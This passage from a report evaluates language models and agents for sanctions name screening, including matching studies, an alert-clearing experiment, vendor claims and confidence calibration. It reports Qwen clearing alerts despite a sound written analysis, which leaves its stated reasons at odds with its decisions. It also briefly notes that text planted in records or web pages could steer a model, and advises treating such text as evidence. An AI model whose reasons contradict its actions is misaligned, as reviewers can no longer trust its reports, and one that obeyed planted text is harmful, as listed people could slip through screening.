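Moving that threshold recovered much of the loss, as described earlier for Marathi. With English questions, it raised the share of true matches accepted from 27% to 88% and the share of false ones from 0% to 7%. For screening, that change would normally be worthwhile. If the same rates applied to the invented bank's alerts, the model would recognise about 16 of the listed customers instead of five, and reviewers would get about 1,300 false alerts instead of none, still far fewer than 20,000. The real number of false alerts would probably be higher,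 because Gopal and colleagues chose most of the non-matching people by occupation and country, whereas people who cause false alerts have names similar to the listed person's.

That choice also made the task easy for much simpler software. A small classifier trained on five measures of similarity, such as shared words and letters, accepted 88% of the true matches in Devanagari and 2% of the false ones. It did better than Qwen even after the researchers adjusted Qwen's threshold. When they rebuilt the false matches using different people with more similar names, the classifier's average accuracy across true and false matches fell from 93% to 80%.

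Gopal and colleagues also changed Qwen's internal calculations as it read the second name. Qwen then accepted 33.5% of true matches in Marathi, up from 6.5%, and 1.5% of false ones. A simple adjustment to its final score did nearly as well, accepting 31% of true matches and 1.2% of false ones. A bank has little reason to try the more complicated method for such a small gain, and it couldn't use that method on a model it reaches only through a vendor's interface.

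Automatically converting the names into Latin letters didn't solve the problem. Five romanisation methods produced the established Latin spelling for between 0.8% and 4.5% of the names. One method rendered Gandhi as "gamdhi" and Eliot as "iliyata". With English questions, Qwen's average accuracy on same-person and different-person pairs was 67% in Devanagari, 55% to 58% with the automatic spellings and 78% with the established ones. Accuracy was higher, at 67% to 73%, when the automatic spelling was added in brackets after the original name instead of replacing it. A bank that has both the original name and the Latin spelling in the passport should therefore give the model both.

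All five models were small by current standards (2 to 24 billion parameters), and the study didn't include Arabic, Cyrillic or Chinese names. The drop could therefore be a different size in a large model reading Arabic. The experiment does show that a model can understand a question and still change its answer when the same names appear in another script.

### Models that can decline to answer

Most of these tests forced models to choose between "same" and "different". In their study of names from the Mongol world, Chen and Zhang also let models answer "ambiguous", which is closer to escalating an alert. The models they tested included Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6, all newer than any model in the three studies above. Given 316 pairs of names without other information, these four models mostly answered "ambiguous".

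| Model | Declined, names only | Correct when it decided, names only | Correct overall, with historical evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 67% | 88% |

The perfect scores on names alone are based on few decisions, only 13 for Sol. A bank that used Sol to compare bare names would make few mistakes but save almost no work, since reviewers would still get 96% of the alerts. Qwen3-8B never declined to decide and was wrong a third of the time. Ordinary accuracy doesn't show this difference because it counts declining as a mistake. By that measure, Sol scored 4% on names alone and Qwen scored 67%.

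The last column covers 108 pairs for which the researchers had a description of each person from a historical source. With this evidence, the four newer models decided nearly every pair correctly. Across scripts, the five models got between 87% and 100% of 60 pairs right. However, scholars had already identified these people, and each had a usable description, while many sanctions entries provide much less information.

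The newer models differed widely when Chen and Zhang gave them descriptions of other people, labelled as such. The GPT-5.6 models declined to judge 78% to 96% of these pairs. Gemini declined only 3% to 6%, and its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. In screening, a web search that returned a namesake's biography could cause the same problem, and the model would have no warning that the biography described someone else.

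### Do newer or specially trained models do better?

*OpenSanctions Pairs* plots F1 against model release date and finds a rising trend between 2023 and late 2025. It concludes that pairwise matching is approaching a practical ceiling and that candidate generation and the handling of uncertain cases now matter more. But the best model in the paper was GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5.2 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 had lower recall than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the test sets varied in size, but they still give a bank good reason to measure recall again before it upgrades a model.

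Dasanaike found similar irregularities in a different task, classifying American voters' race from their names and counties. GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in all four states tested. Setting GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning to high cut its accuracy from 73% to 33%, because it labelled 91% of the voters White. Both this task and name matching depend on what a model has learned about names, and general improvements in a model don't guarantee that it will handle names better.

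Dasanaike's test on six languages also shows how much harder matching is when software must search for the match. One system, fuzzylink, used GPT-5.2 to label examples from the data and then learned from those labels. It found 59% of the correct English names, and 78% of the matches it reported were right, both lower than EnsembleLink's results. The 99% in *OpenSanctions Pairs* isn't comparable, because the software had already found the pairs there, and the model often saw more than a name.

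Another option is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil apply it to name matching in *Structure-guided entity resolution* (2026), a conference paper that Huyut cites. Fine-tuning could in principle correct both weaknesses that Gopal and colleagues identified, by adjusting the model's threshold for a match and teaching it how names change between scripts.

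Training a smaller model requires suitable examples, which are scarce for the names that cause the most trouble. Only about 0.1% of the million records in *OpenSanctions Pairs* have a main name in Arabic script, and 0.4% have one in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The data's licence also rules out commercial use. A bank could use a larger model to label the bank's own examples, but the smaller model may then copy the larger one's mistakes. In Dasanaike's race test, about 1,200 labels from Gemini 3.0 Flash raised a tiny model's accuracy from 7% to 76%, still below Gemini's 83%.

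### Why the results disagree

Allen and Hatfield's models found 11% more true matches than letter-based software, while nearly every model in *OpenSanctions Pairs* found fewer than the rule-based matcher. Different baselines probably explain much of this conflict. Allen and Hatfield averaged their results over fairly strict thresholds, at which letter-based methods miss many variants. OpenSanctions set its matcher to flag almost anything plausible and leave the review to analysts, so a model had little room to improve on its recall. A vendor can therefore make a model look better at finding listed people by comparing it with a strict matcher.

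The studies agree more closely that secondary identifiers help. Chen and Zhang's newer models mostly declined to answer until they were given evidence about the people, and then they were almost always right. In Dasanaike's tests on place names, adding the country and region raised EnsembleLink's F1 from 70% to 95%. A bank that sends only the two names loses this benefit with any model.

The experiments also suggest using a loose matcher first and then a model, because the rule-based matcher in *OpenSanctions Pairs* accepted too many pairs and several of the models rejected too many. This combination would remove most false alerts, but each step would miss some listed people. If the letter-comparison screen from Huyut's experiment finds 93% of listed people and the model keeps 99% of those, the combined recall is 92%. If the model keeps only 92%, the combined recall is 86%. A bank could limit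 this loss by letting the model clear an alert only if it can point to a specific conflict, such as a different passport number, and never because the names look different.

Before relying on a model to match Arabic names, a bank would need to test it on about 300 true pairs. If the model wrongly rejected 1% of true pairs, a test of that size would be fairly sure to show at least one error. The largest test samples in *OpenSanctions Pairs* had 9,800 pairs, or 19,600 records, of which only about 20 would have had a main name in Arabic script.

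## Agents that clear alerts: an experiment and reports from use

In the pairwise tests, language models had to decide whether two records describe the same person. A reviewer clearing an alert must instead decide whether the evidence is strong enough to close the case, so an alert may still have to go to level 2 even if the customer is probably innocent.

A matching formula only scores a pair of names. A model with a written policy can explain why the earlier alert on Abdurrahman Hayri should go to level 2. It can also read free text, such as a note about the customer's job. An agent with web access can look for more evidence.

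These abilities allow new kinds of mistakes. A model can misapply the policy, mistake a namesake's biography for the customer's, or write a correct analysis and then make the wrong decision. It's also harder to adjust than a matcher. A bank can lower a matcher's threshold by one point and count the extra alerts, but what a model accepts as "clear evidence" depends on the wording of its instructions. The bank has to rerun its test cases to see the effect of a new wording.

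### A test on the British and EU lists

The main public test of this job is Huyut's experiment of November 2026, which used 7,103 entries from the British and EU lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of these customers, 1,200 were listed people, 200 for each of six kinds of name:

- the exact primary name
- a good-quality alias
- a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name
- a Turkish romanisation of a Cyrillic name
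- a name with its words reordered or a part missing
- a name with one or two typing errors

Half of the listed people had a date of birth that matched the list. The other half had one with the day and month swapped, the year off by one, or one wrong digit in the day.

The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some shared a listed person's name but were born at least five years earlier or later. The "near-name" customers had a listed person's date of birth and a different but similar-looking surname. The rest had random dates of birth and either common Turkish names or names recombined from the lists.

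The letter-comparison screen raised 5,823 alerts, and adding an embedding search brought the total to 7,383. Under the 291-word policy for reviewing them, small date discrepancies didn't count as conflicts, and names that differed only in spelling, transliteration, word order or a missing part didn't count as different names.

Three simple rules served as baselines. The first escalated every alert. The second escalated only exact matches on date of birth, and it missed 49% of the listed people because half of them had a small discrepancy in that date. The third, called the date rule here, cleared an alert if the dates conflicted under the policy and escalated any other alert whose names scored at least 85.

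The three language models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download. Each model judged the name and the date separately and gave a decision with a reason. The models couldn't search and had extended reasoning turned off, so they were simpler than most products sold as agents. If a reply was unreadable, the alert went to level 2. A fourth model, GLM-5.3, was excluded after the pilot because only 59% of its replies contained a readable decision. Its hidden reasoning had used up the space for an answer.

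The table gives the results for alerts from the letter-comparison screen. The corrected column leaves out 20 customers affected by an error in the test data.

| Method | Listed people missed, of 1,117 | Corrected, of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 1,653 | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 20 | 0 | 298 | 24.4 |
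| DeepSeek | 21 | 21 | 206 | 16.9 |
| Qwen | 25 | 24 | 86 | 7.0 |
| Gemma | 17 | 17 | 7 | 0.6 |

The models missed between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. Gemma missed the fewest and also escalated the fewest innocent customers, 98% fewer than the date rule did.

That saving is probably larger than a real bank would see. The date rule cleared 82% of the innocent customers without a model, and the 298 it escalated were the near-name customers, whose dates of birth matched the list exactly. Few innocent people match a listed person so closely on both name and full date of birth, and an analyst would have good reason to look again at one who did. A model might help more with payments that include no date of birth, but every customer and list entry in this test had one.

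The experiment also had no human analysts. It therefore can't show whether a model would miss more listed people than the staff it replaced.

### An error in the test data

Huyut registered the hypotheses and tests before running the models. All three models passed the safety test, which required a miss rate at most two percentage points higher than the date rule's.

However, the date rule had missed 20 listed people when it should have missed none, because no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date of birth. Huyut traced all the misses to the program that created the customers. To make a small discrepancy, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day. If this gave an impossible or very late day, it used the 18th instead. This could change a birth date from the 30th to the 18th, which is a conflict under the policy.

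The error affected 21 customers, 20 of whom had triggered an alert. The policy said to clear these 20, and the date rule did. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. Because the customers were listed people, the scoring counted the escalations as successes and the date rule's clearances as failures, even though the policy required clearing them.

Without those customers, the date rule missed nobody and none of the models passed. The 95% confidence intervals for the extra misses now reached 2.5 points for Gemma, 2.9 for DeepSeek and 3.2 for Qwen, so any of the models could be more than two points worse than the rule. The test doesn't prove that any of them is, and the estimates for Gemma and DeepSeek are still below two. But all three models clearly missed more listed people than the rule did.

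In the pilot, two affected customers had already raised the date rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut didn't investigate. A bank that builds its own test could include a rule that should make no mistakes, and treat any mistake by that rule as a sign that the test is probably faulty.

The 20 customers also show a weakness in the rule, which was perfect only when every listed person's recorded date stayed within the policy's tolerance. Dates in real records can fall outside it, for example when someone converts a date from another calendar or enters a placeholder, and the rule would then clear the listed person. The models escalated nearly all of the 20, but this is a small accidental sample, it isn't clear why they did so, and they might not do the same when the errors are larger.

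At the costs assumed earlier for the invented bank, Gemma would still be a poor replacement for the date rule. With 20,000 false alerts, it would save about 3,500 reviews, worth €70,000, but it would also clear 0.29 more listed customers on average, at an expected cost of €144,000. Gemma would be cheaper only if a missed match cost less than about €245,000. This calculation assumes that the bank has as many near-name customers as the test did.

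### A correct reason with the wrong decision

The models missed similar numbers of people, but for different reasons. The table classifies each miss by what the model wrote about the listed person's entry. It again excludes the affected customers.

| Model | Missed | Wrongly found a date conflict | Wrongly called the name different | Cleared against its own assessment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
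| Qwen | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

In 20 of DeepSeek's 21 misses, the customer had a small date discrepancy, which DeepSeek usually called a conflict even though the policy lists these discrepancies as harmless. Models in *OpenSanctions Pairs* made the same kind of mistake, but their instructions didn't specify which discrepancies to ignore.

Gemma mostly failed on names, treating names with reordered words or typing errors as different. Its tendency to call names different probably also explains why it correctly cleared so many of the near-name customers.

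Qwen's failure is the most worrying for a bank that relies on written reasons. In 17 cases it correctly classified the name as the same or a variant and found no conflict between the dates, but cleared the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the reason would see a sound analysis and might approve the decision. Checking the stated facts wouldn't reveal the error, because they were right.

Ordinary software can catch this failure. If the name field contains "variant" and the date field contains "minor discrepancy", the policy permits only one decision, so the software can overrule any other. This check would have reduced Qwen's misses from 24 to 7. It would also have changed some decisions on innocent customers, but probably on no more than about 100 alerts, because the models' decisions followed their own assessments at least 98.6% of the time.

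A few lines of code can also compare the dates, and more accurately than the three models, which judged the date correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts. Huyut suggests letting code decide whether the dates conflict and using the model only to judge the name. If the models' other judgements stayed the same, the two changes together would leave three misses for DeepSeek, 11 for Gemma and one for Qwen, which originally had the most.

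Nobody has tested this combination. The projection uses the same customers that revealed the faults, so it's likely to be too optimistic. A model might also judge names differently once it no longer had to judge dates. But the numbers show that a bank shouldn't choose a model by its overall miss rate alone, because some failures are much easier to repair than others.

### Most losses came before the models

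The first search had already missed more listed people than any of the models did. Letter comparison found only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names and 90.5% of the Turkish romanisations of Cyrillic names. Embeddings recovered 11 of the 19 missing Cyrillic names but only 10 of the 62 missing Arabic ones. Huyut attributes the difference to the lists, which often include the original Cyrillic spelling.

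The next table follows all 1,200 listed customers through both stages, including the few with faulty dates.

| | Letter comparison | Letter comparison and embeddings |
|---|---:|---:|
| No alert | 83 | 61 |
| Cleared by Gemma | 17 | 19 |
| Cleared by DeepSeek | 21 | 21 |
| Cleared by Qwen | 25 | 26 |
| Sent to level 2 with Gemma | 1,100 | 1,120 |

With letter comparison alone, the screen found 93.1% of the listed people. Gemma kept 98.5% of those, so 91.7% reached level 2. The screen caused 77% to 83% of the losses, depending on the model.

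These proportions depend on the mix of names. The screen missed none of the 600 customers with an exact name, an alias, or reordered or missing words, so any losses among them came from the models reviewing the alerts. At a bank whose listed customers mostly use the spelling on the list, the reviewer would account for more of the losses than the screen.

The extra alerts from the embedding search would normally mean much more work. With Gemma as the reviewer, 20 more listed people reached level 2, while innocent customers were still escalated at a rate of 0.6 per 1,000. The date rule gained almost nothing from the embedding search. It cleared nearly all the alerts that only the embeddings had found, because those names scored below 85.

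Cheap first reviews could therefore change the earlier calculation about thresholds. Suppose a model's review costs one cent and the model passes on as few false alerts as Gemma did, each costing €20 at level 2. A false alert would then cost about nine cents on average. The cut-off for a worthwhile alert would fall from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 5 million, and the invented bank could afford a threshold of 80 or lower. The strongest argument for using a model at level 1 is that this wider search would catch people whom no reviewer now sees. That benefit depends on the model handling less similar names as well as it handled these.

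The models took between 1.4 and 9.4 seconds per alert with 12 requests running at once, so 20,000 alerts would take between 40 minutes and four and a half hours. That is fast enough for most settings, including overnight rescreening, but the slower models couldn't reliably clear an instant payment in time.

### Two models that check each other

OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* describes a process in regular use for a related task. OpenSanctions combines many official lists, so it has to work out which records describe the same person. An ordinary matcher first suggests a pair. One language model, the "analyst", decides whether to merge the records, and another, the "senior reviewer", looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the two models disagree, the pair goes to a human.

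Both models receive written instructions specific to the type of record. The instructions for terrorist groups warn against merging the Real IRA, the Provisional IRA and the Continuity IRA, which are separate organisations with similar names. The instructions for senior politicians explain that the CIA's list of world leaders is often out of date. An ordinary matcher would need special rules or training data to use this kind of knowledge.

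In one case, the analyst model proposed merging two records of a Chinese politician because the name in Chinese characters, month of birth and ethnicity all matched. The reviewer model flagged that one record listed him in the Ningxia delegation to the National People's Congress and the other in the Gansu delegation. A delegate can represent different provinces in different terms, so the records could still describe the same man, but the discrepancy was a good reason to have a human check.

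Another pair scored 0.97 out of 1 on its structured data. Both records described a substitute member of an Austrian municipal council, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. The process correctly kept the records separate because Schlins and Schruns are different villages.

The models have also had trouble recognizing that a defence minister could later become prime minister, because the jobs are so different. The same inference worked for the two villages. Different offices suggest different people only if one person is unlikely to have held both, which a model has to judge from its knowledge of politics.

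OpenSanctions says the process has reduced the number of people split across several records. Its staff used to have to check every uncertain pair by hand, and they never reached many of them. OpenSanctions gives no error rates and chose its own examples. A wrong merge would pass to anyone who screens against the database, including many banks. For example, an innocent politician's date of birth could end up in a listed person's profile and cause a false alert elsewhere.

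A second model helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 2% of true matches, and a person reviews every match that they don't both reject. If their errors are independent, both reject only one in 2,500 true matches. If they always fail on the same matches, both reject 2%, the same share as one model alone.

Different models probably share some errors but not others. Huyut's three models mostly failed in different ways, which is a reason to combine models from different developers. But all three also reported some date conflicts that didn't exist, and models in *OpenSanctions Pairs* often rejected true matches written in different scripts. A second model may therefore help least with transliterated names, where a bank most needs it. Measuring this would require a count of the listed people whom both models missed, which neither Huyut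 nor OpenSanctions gives.

### What banks and vendors report

Banks that use agents mostly report how much time the agents save. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), an American bank with $34.6 billion in assets, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts for fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, American Banker). *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, from the bank's supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, gives the same figure for sanctions alerts and for the extra checks on riskier customers. In it, David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, says investigators used to gather information by hand from several systems and so began their cases with different evidence.

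Dawson also says on Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* page that the agents identified "100% of cases requiring further review" in FNBO's quality checks. The page doesn't include the number of such cases, and a perfect result on a handful would mean little. Cases that need further review are also much more common than true matches, so the figure is weak evidence that the agents would catch a listed person.

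Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced in June that more than 650 institutions had adopted its agents since late 2025, and that its sanctions agent had cut alert review work by "up to" 90%. FNBO and an unnamed credit union with $20 billion in assets both report a 50% reduction, so 90% seems to be the best result rather than a typical one. The announcement gives no figure for missed true matches.

The agent had previously made recommendations to an analyst, but in the same announcement Nasdaq Verafin said that from the third quarter of 2026 institutions could let some of its agents close false alerts on their own. This is a much bigger change than faster research, because an analyst who reads a recommendation may notice a mistake, while nobody routinely looks at an alert that the agent has closed. In the EU, Article 76(5) may require human intervention in some of these decisions.

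SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) describes a trial at an unnamed large American financial institution. The agents researched names on the web, checked relationships between people, and sent a case to a person if they couldn't find enough evidence. SymphonyAI reports that the agents removed 99% of false alerts and agreed with human investigators in more than 98% of cases.

Agreement with investigators is a poor measure of safety when true matches are rare. The invented bank has about 19 true alerts and 20,000 false ones. A program that cleared every alert would agree with a perfect investigator 99.9% of the time and miss every listed customer.

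OCBC, a large bank in Singapore, uses agents earlier in the process. According to OCBC (2026), its HELIOS system gathers and checks much of the KYC information on a wealthy customer before a banker contacts them. Its private bank has begun to use the system in Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai, and says it can now open an account in 15 business days, compared with about six weeks in the industry. Staff still make the final decision. OCBC gives no error rates. HELIOS also recommends prospective customers to bankers, so it can both check a person for problems and recommend them as a customer. Anyone who tests the system should check that its recommendations don't affect its KYC checks.

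Automated clearing is older than language-model agents. Standard Chartered's *We’ve partnered with regulatory technology firm Silent Eight* describes software that learned from analysts' past decisions, recommended whether to treat each name alert as a true or false match, and explained why in plain English. Software trained this way can repeat the analysts' mistakes, including undetected ones in which they cleared a listed person. By February 2024, according to Silent Eight (2024), HSBC was extending its use of the company's software from name screening to closing alerts on transactions in real time.

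Nearly all of these reports come from banks or their suppliers. The research on ARIA, an agent used at TikTok Pay, is an exception. That research measures both kinds of error, and the next section discusses it.

Supervisors could provide more independent evidence through sandboxes, where they oversee firms' tests of new technology. Ten banks, including HSBC, Citibank and Standard Chartered, joined the first group in Hong Kong's sandbox for generative AI. The proposed uses in the Hong Kong government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) include KYC checks that draw on free text. According to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), the banks tested ways to limit invented facts in the models' output, and a second group would study using AI to manage the risks of other AI.

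In its later guide, *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), the HKMA expects banks to explain how their models work and to manage bias, changes in performance and overreliance on the output. The guide's four case studies cover transaction monitoring, face recognition and finding accounts that move criminal money, so they don't show how well agents match names.

In Britain, the second group of firms in the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox can use Anthropic's Claude models to develop tools, including some for detecting economic crime and automating compliance. The FCA also runs live tests of AI and has promised a report on good and poor practice later in the year (FCA, 2026). If that report included miss rates by script, it would fill the largest gap in the evidence from banks.

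### Agents that search the news

Some agents search for adverse media, which is news that links a customer to crime. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes one that searches the web for a name and reads the top ten results. A language model scores each page from 0 to 1 on whether it describes a person with that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the reported activity is. The model then combines the evidence into a final risk score.

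The researchers tested the agent with three models on four groups of people. The average scores rose in the expected order:

| Group | Average risk score, range across models |
|---|---:|
| Computer science researchers | 0.02–0.03 |
| PEPs | 0.06–0.09 |
| People on regulators' watchlists | 0.17–0.18 |
| People on the SDN list | 0.73–0.86 |

This test is fairly easy because well-known researchers have many harmless web pages about their work, while a search for someone on the SDN list may simply find reports of the sanctions. The table also gives averages, so it can't show how many listed people would fall below a chosen threshold.

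A more serious weakness of the identity question is that it only tests whether a page describes "a person named" X, so a page about someone else with the same name would pass. To separate two people called Zhang Wei, the agent would have to check whether the page describes the customer by comparing details such as age, employer and city. Gemini made a similar mistake in Chen and Zhang's tests, when it relied on descriptions of the wrong people.

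Chernakov and colleagues accept that their agent may confuse namesakes or fail to connect reports that spell one person's name differently. They chose PEPs with names in Latin letters and used only English sources. The agent could therefore give a low score to a listed person whose crimes were reported only in Arabic or Russian newspapers. A bank should record such a low score as the result of a limited search, not as evidence that the customer is innocent.

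### Risks that nobody has measured yet

Researchers have seen the invented date conflicts, rejected spellings and contradictory decisions in tests. The evidence for several other risks is weaker. For example, someone could write text in a record or on a web page to influence the model that reads it, so a bank should have the model treat such text as evidence and never as instructions.

A bank's own notes can also mislead a model, even if nobody intended them to. OpenSanctions gives the example of Coutts, a British private bank whose internal file on the politician Nigel Farage, leaked in 2023, mixed insults with financial facts. An agent that read such a file while reviewing an alert might treat an employee's opinion as evidence about the customer's identity. No published test seems to measure how often this happens. Until one does, a bank could limit the agent to the factual parts of the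 file, such as addresses, employers and dates.

Laws on where banks keep their data limit which models they can use. Turkish banks must keep their main and backup information systems in Turkey, including any cloud services, and can send personal data abroad only under strict conditions. This may exclude the most accurate models if their developers offer them only from data centres abroad. Huyut therefore tested only models with downloadable weights, which a bank can run itself or through a domestic provider. Huyut also ran a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, locally during the pilot. It missed four of 112 listed people (3.6%), too few to show that it was worse than the others.

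Running a model locally has the clear advantage that the bank can keep the same version for as long as it likes. A provider can change a hosted model, and the new version may apply the same policy differently. Average quality could improve while the model became more likely to clear alerts on Turkish spellings of Arabic names. There seems to be no published case of this at a bank, but in *OpenSanctions Pairs* a newer Claude model missed about twice as many true matches as an older one.

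A bank can protect itself by rerunning a fixed set of test alerts before it accepts a new version of the model, and at regular intervals if the provider doesn't announce its changes. The set has to include many listed people. With 1,000 of them, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% would mean about 40 misses instead of 20, which is unlikely to be chance. With 100, it would mean about four instead of two, which is too few for the bank to tell whether the model had become worse.

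## How an agent should show its uncertainty to a human reviewer

Even if an agent clears alerts well, people still have to check some of its decisions, and EU law may require that they be able to change the outcome. Reviewers need to know which parts of a case the agent was unsure about. A single confidence score is little help, because the agent can be certain about one part and have no information about another.

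### Four kinds of doubt

- Is it the same name? "Hayri" can stand for surnames that begin with three different Arabic letters. The name in its original script usually settles this.
- Is it the same person? Two men can share a name in every script, so the answer depends on secondary identifiers.
- Are the records complete and current? A list entry may give only a year of birth, or the listing may have changed. The reviewer at Bank of Scotland knew who the customer was but wrongly believed that Britain had delisted him.
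- Does the policy settle the case? The facts may be clear while the policy is silent on, for example, whether a matching year of birth is enough to escalate.

An agent should list its doubts separately because each needs a different remedy. A specialist can identify an Arabic name, the customer can supply a passport, the official list shows whether a listing is still in force, and the compliance department can fill a gap in the policy. If an agent is 99% sure about the name but has no date of birth, showing only the 99% would mislead the reviewer.

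### Measuring a model's doubt

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one along with its answer. Software can instead calculate one from the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, or by asking the same question several times. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence from repeated runs as the share that give the most common answer, so eight "match" decisions in ten runs give 80%.

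*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. The last three columns show how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. The combined method uses both word probabilities and agreement between runs.

| Questions | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Ranking: stated confidence | Ranking: word probability | Ranking: combined |
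|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes or no | 78% | 90% | 65% | 67% | 69% |
| Reading comprehension | 87% | 98% | 57% | 84% | 84% |
| Trivia | 50% | 68% | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| School mathematics | 65% | 99% | 55% | 84% | 79% |

The model overstated its confidence on all four sets. The yes-or-no questions are most like a decision on an alert, and no method ranked those answers well. Repeating a run also won't reveal consistent mistakes. For example, a model that always treats a swapped day and month as a conflict will give the same wrong answer every time.

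Stronger models are better calibrated on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that newer models aren't always better calibrated, so a bank has to test each version.

Leading models can be confident in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, 72% of the models' wrong answers came with a reported confidence of at least 80. Correcting the automatic grader's mistakes lowered that share to about 50%. Without the irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers, and 17% were wrong. Sending a reviewer only the answers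 with confidence below 90 would have caught none of those errors.

Good average calibration can also hide large errors. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to match records of products, publications, songs and companies. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy averaged 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the data, but was 31 to 93 points in the worst confidence band. Some of those bands probably contained very few pairs, which makes their gaps less certain. But RoBERTa was nearly always close to certain, so the average reveals little about the uncertain pairs a reviewer would want to see.

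### Confidence in other languages

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English trivia, the same trivia in Marathi, and 201 questions about local news from Marathi-speaking India. The table shows the average gap between each model's accuracy and the confidence it stated after answering.

| Model | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
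|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 19 points | 19 points | 29 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 points | 12 points | 26 points |

Translation made little difference, but local knowledge made a large one. Kale notes that the question sets also differed in other ways, so local knowledge may not be the only cause. Name screening is probably more like the local questions, since a model can read Malay well and still lack the knowledge to classify "Siti" as part of someone's name or a title. Its confidence may not fall when it lacks that knowledge. Among 200 wrong answers that Kale's annotators classified, those with invented facts had the highest confidence.

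The way confidence is measured can hide differences between languages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that stated confidence and word probabilities persistently disagree, and that models do worse in other languages than in English. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), researchers gave a model mathematics questions in several languages, then asked it in English whether its answers were right. The calibration error from this check was nearly the same for every language, while three other measures showed wide differences. A bank that uses an English question to test an agent's confidence on Arabic names could therefore miss a weakness.

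### A second model, or a statistical guarantee

A second model can catch some mistakes that the first makes with high confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave one model's answer to another and measured how low a probability the second model assigned to the text. In tests of general knowledge and mathematics, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The benefit is limited when models make the same mistakes. In Sánchez's test, the six models' errors overlapped more than chance would explain, although the amount of overlap depended heavily on how the answers were graded.

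Conformal methods turn a model's probabilities into a rule for handing alerts to people. The bank takes past alerts with known outcomes and finds the probability cut-off that, say, 90% of the right answers pass. For a new alert, the agent keeps each answer that passes the cut-off. If it keeps both "match" and "no match", or neither, a person decides.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, compared a single cut-off with separate cut-offs for rare and common cases on 15 datasets, including card fraud and equipment failures. With a single cut-off, the list of possible answers included the right one for only 30.5% of rare cases, because common cases dominated the calculation. Separate cut-offs raised this to 92.2%, but sent 38.3% of all cases to human reviewers.

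Setting a separate cut-off for true matches requires enough past matches, because with n of them the method can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n + 1). The invented bank's 19 true alerts would therefore support a guarantee of at most 95%, and a 99% guarantee would require at least 99 matches. The bank could add invented test customers to reach that number, but the guarantee would then hold only if real listed customers resembled them.

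*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the error rate among the answers a system accepts. This is a poor target for cleared alerts because true matches are so rare that a program could meet it by clearing every alert.

### ARIA, an agent that asks for help

ARIA screens customers' names at TikTok Pay. Its confidence rating comes with a specific question for an expert. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, describe how it handles a possible match:

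1. It makes a provisional decision and gives a reason.
2. It answers set questions about that decision, such as what evidence supports it, what it has assumed, and whether it knows the relevant naming customs and rules.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If the rating is moderate or low and it has questions left in its quota, it sends an expert a question together with its self-assessment.
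5. It stores the expert's answer with the date and marks any rule that the answer replaces as out of date.

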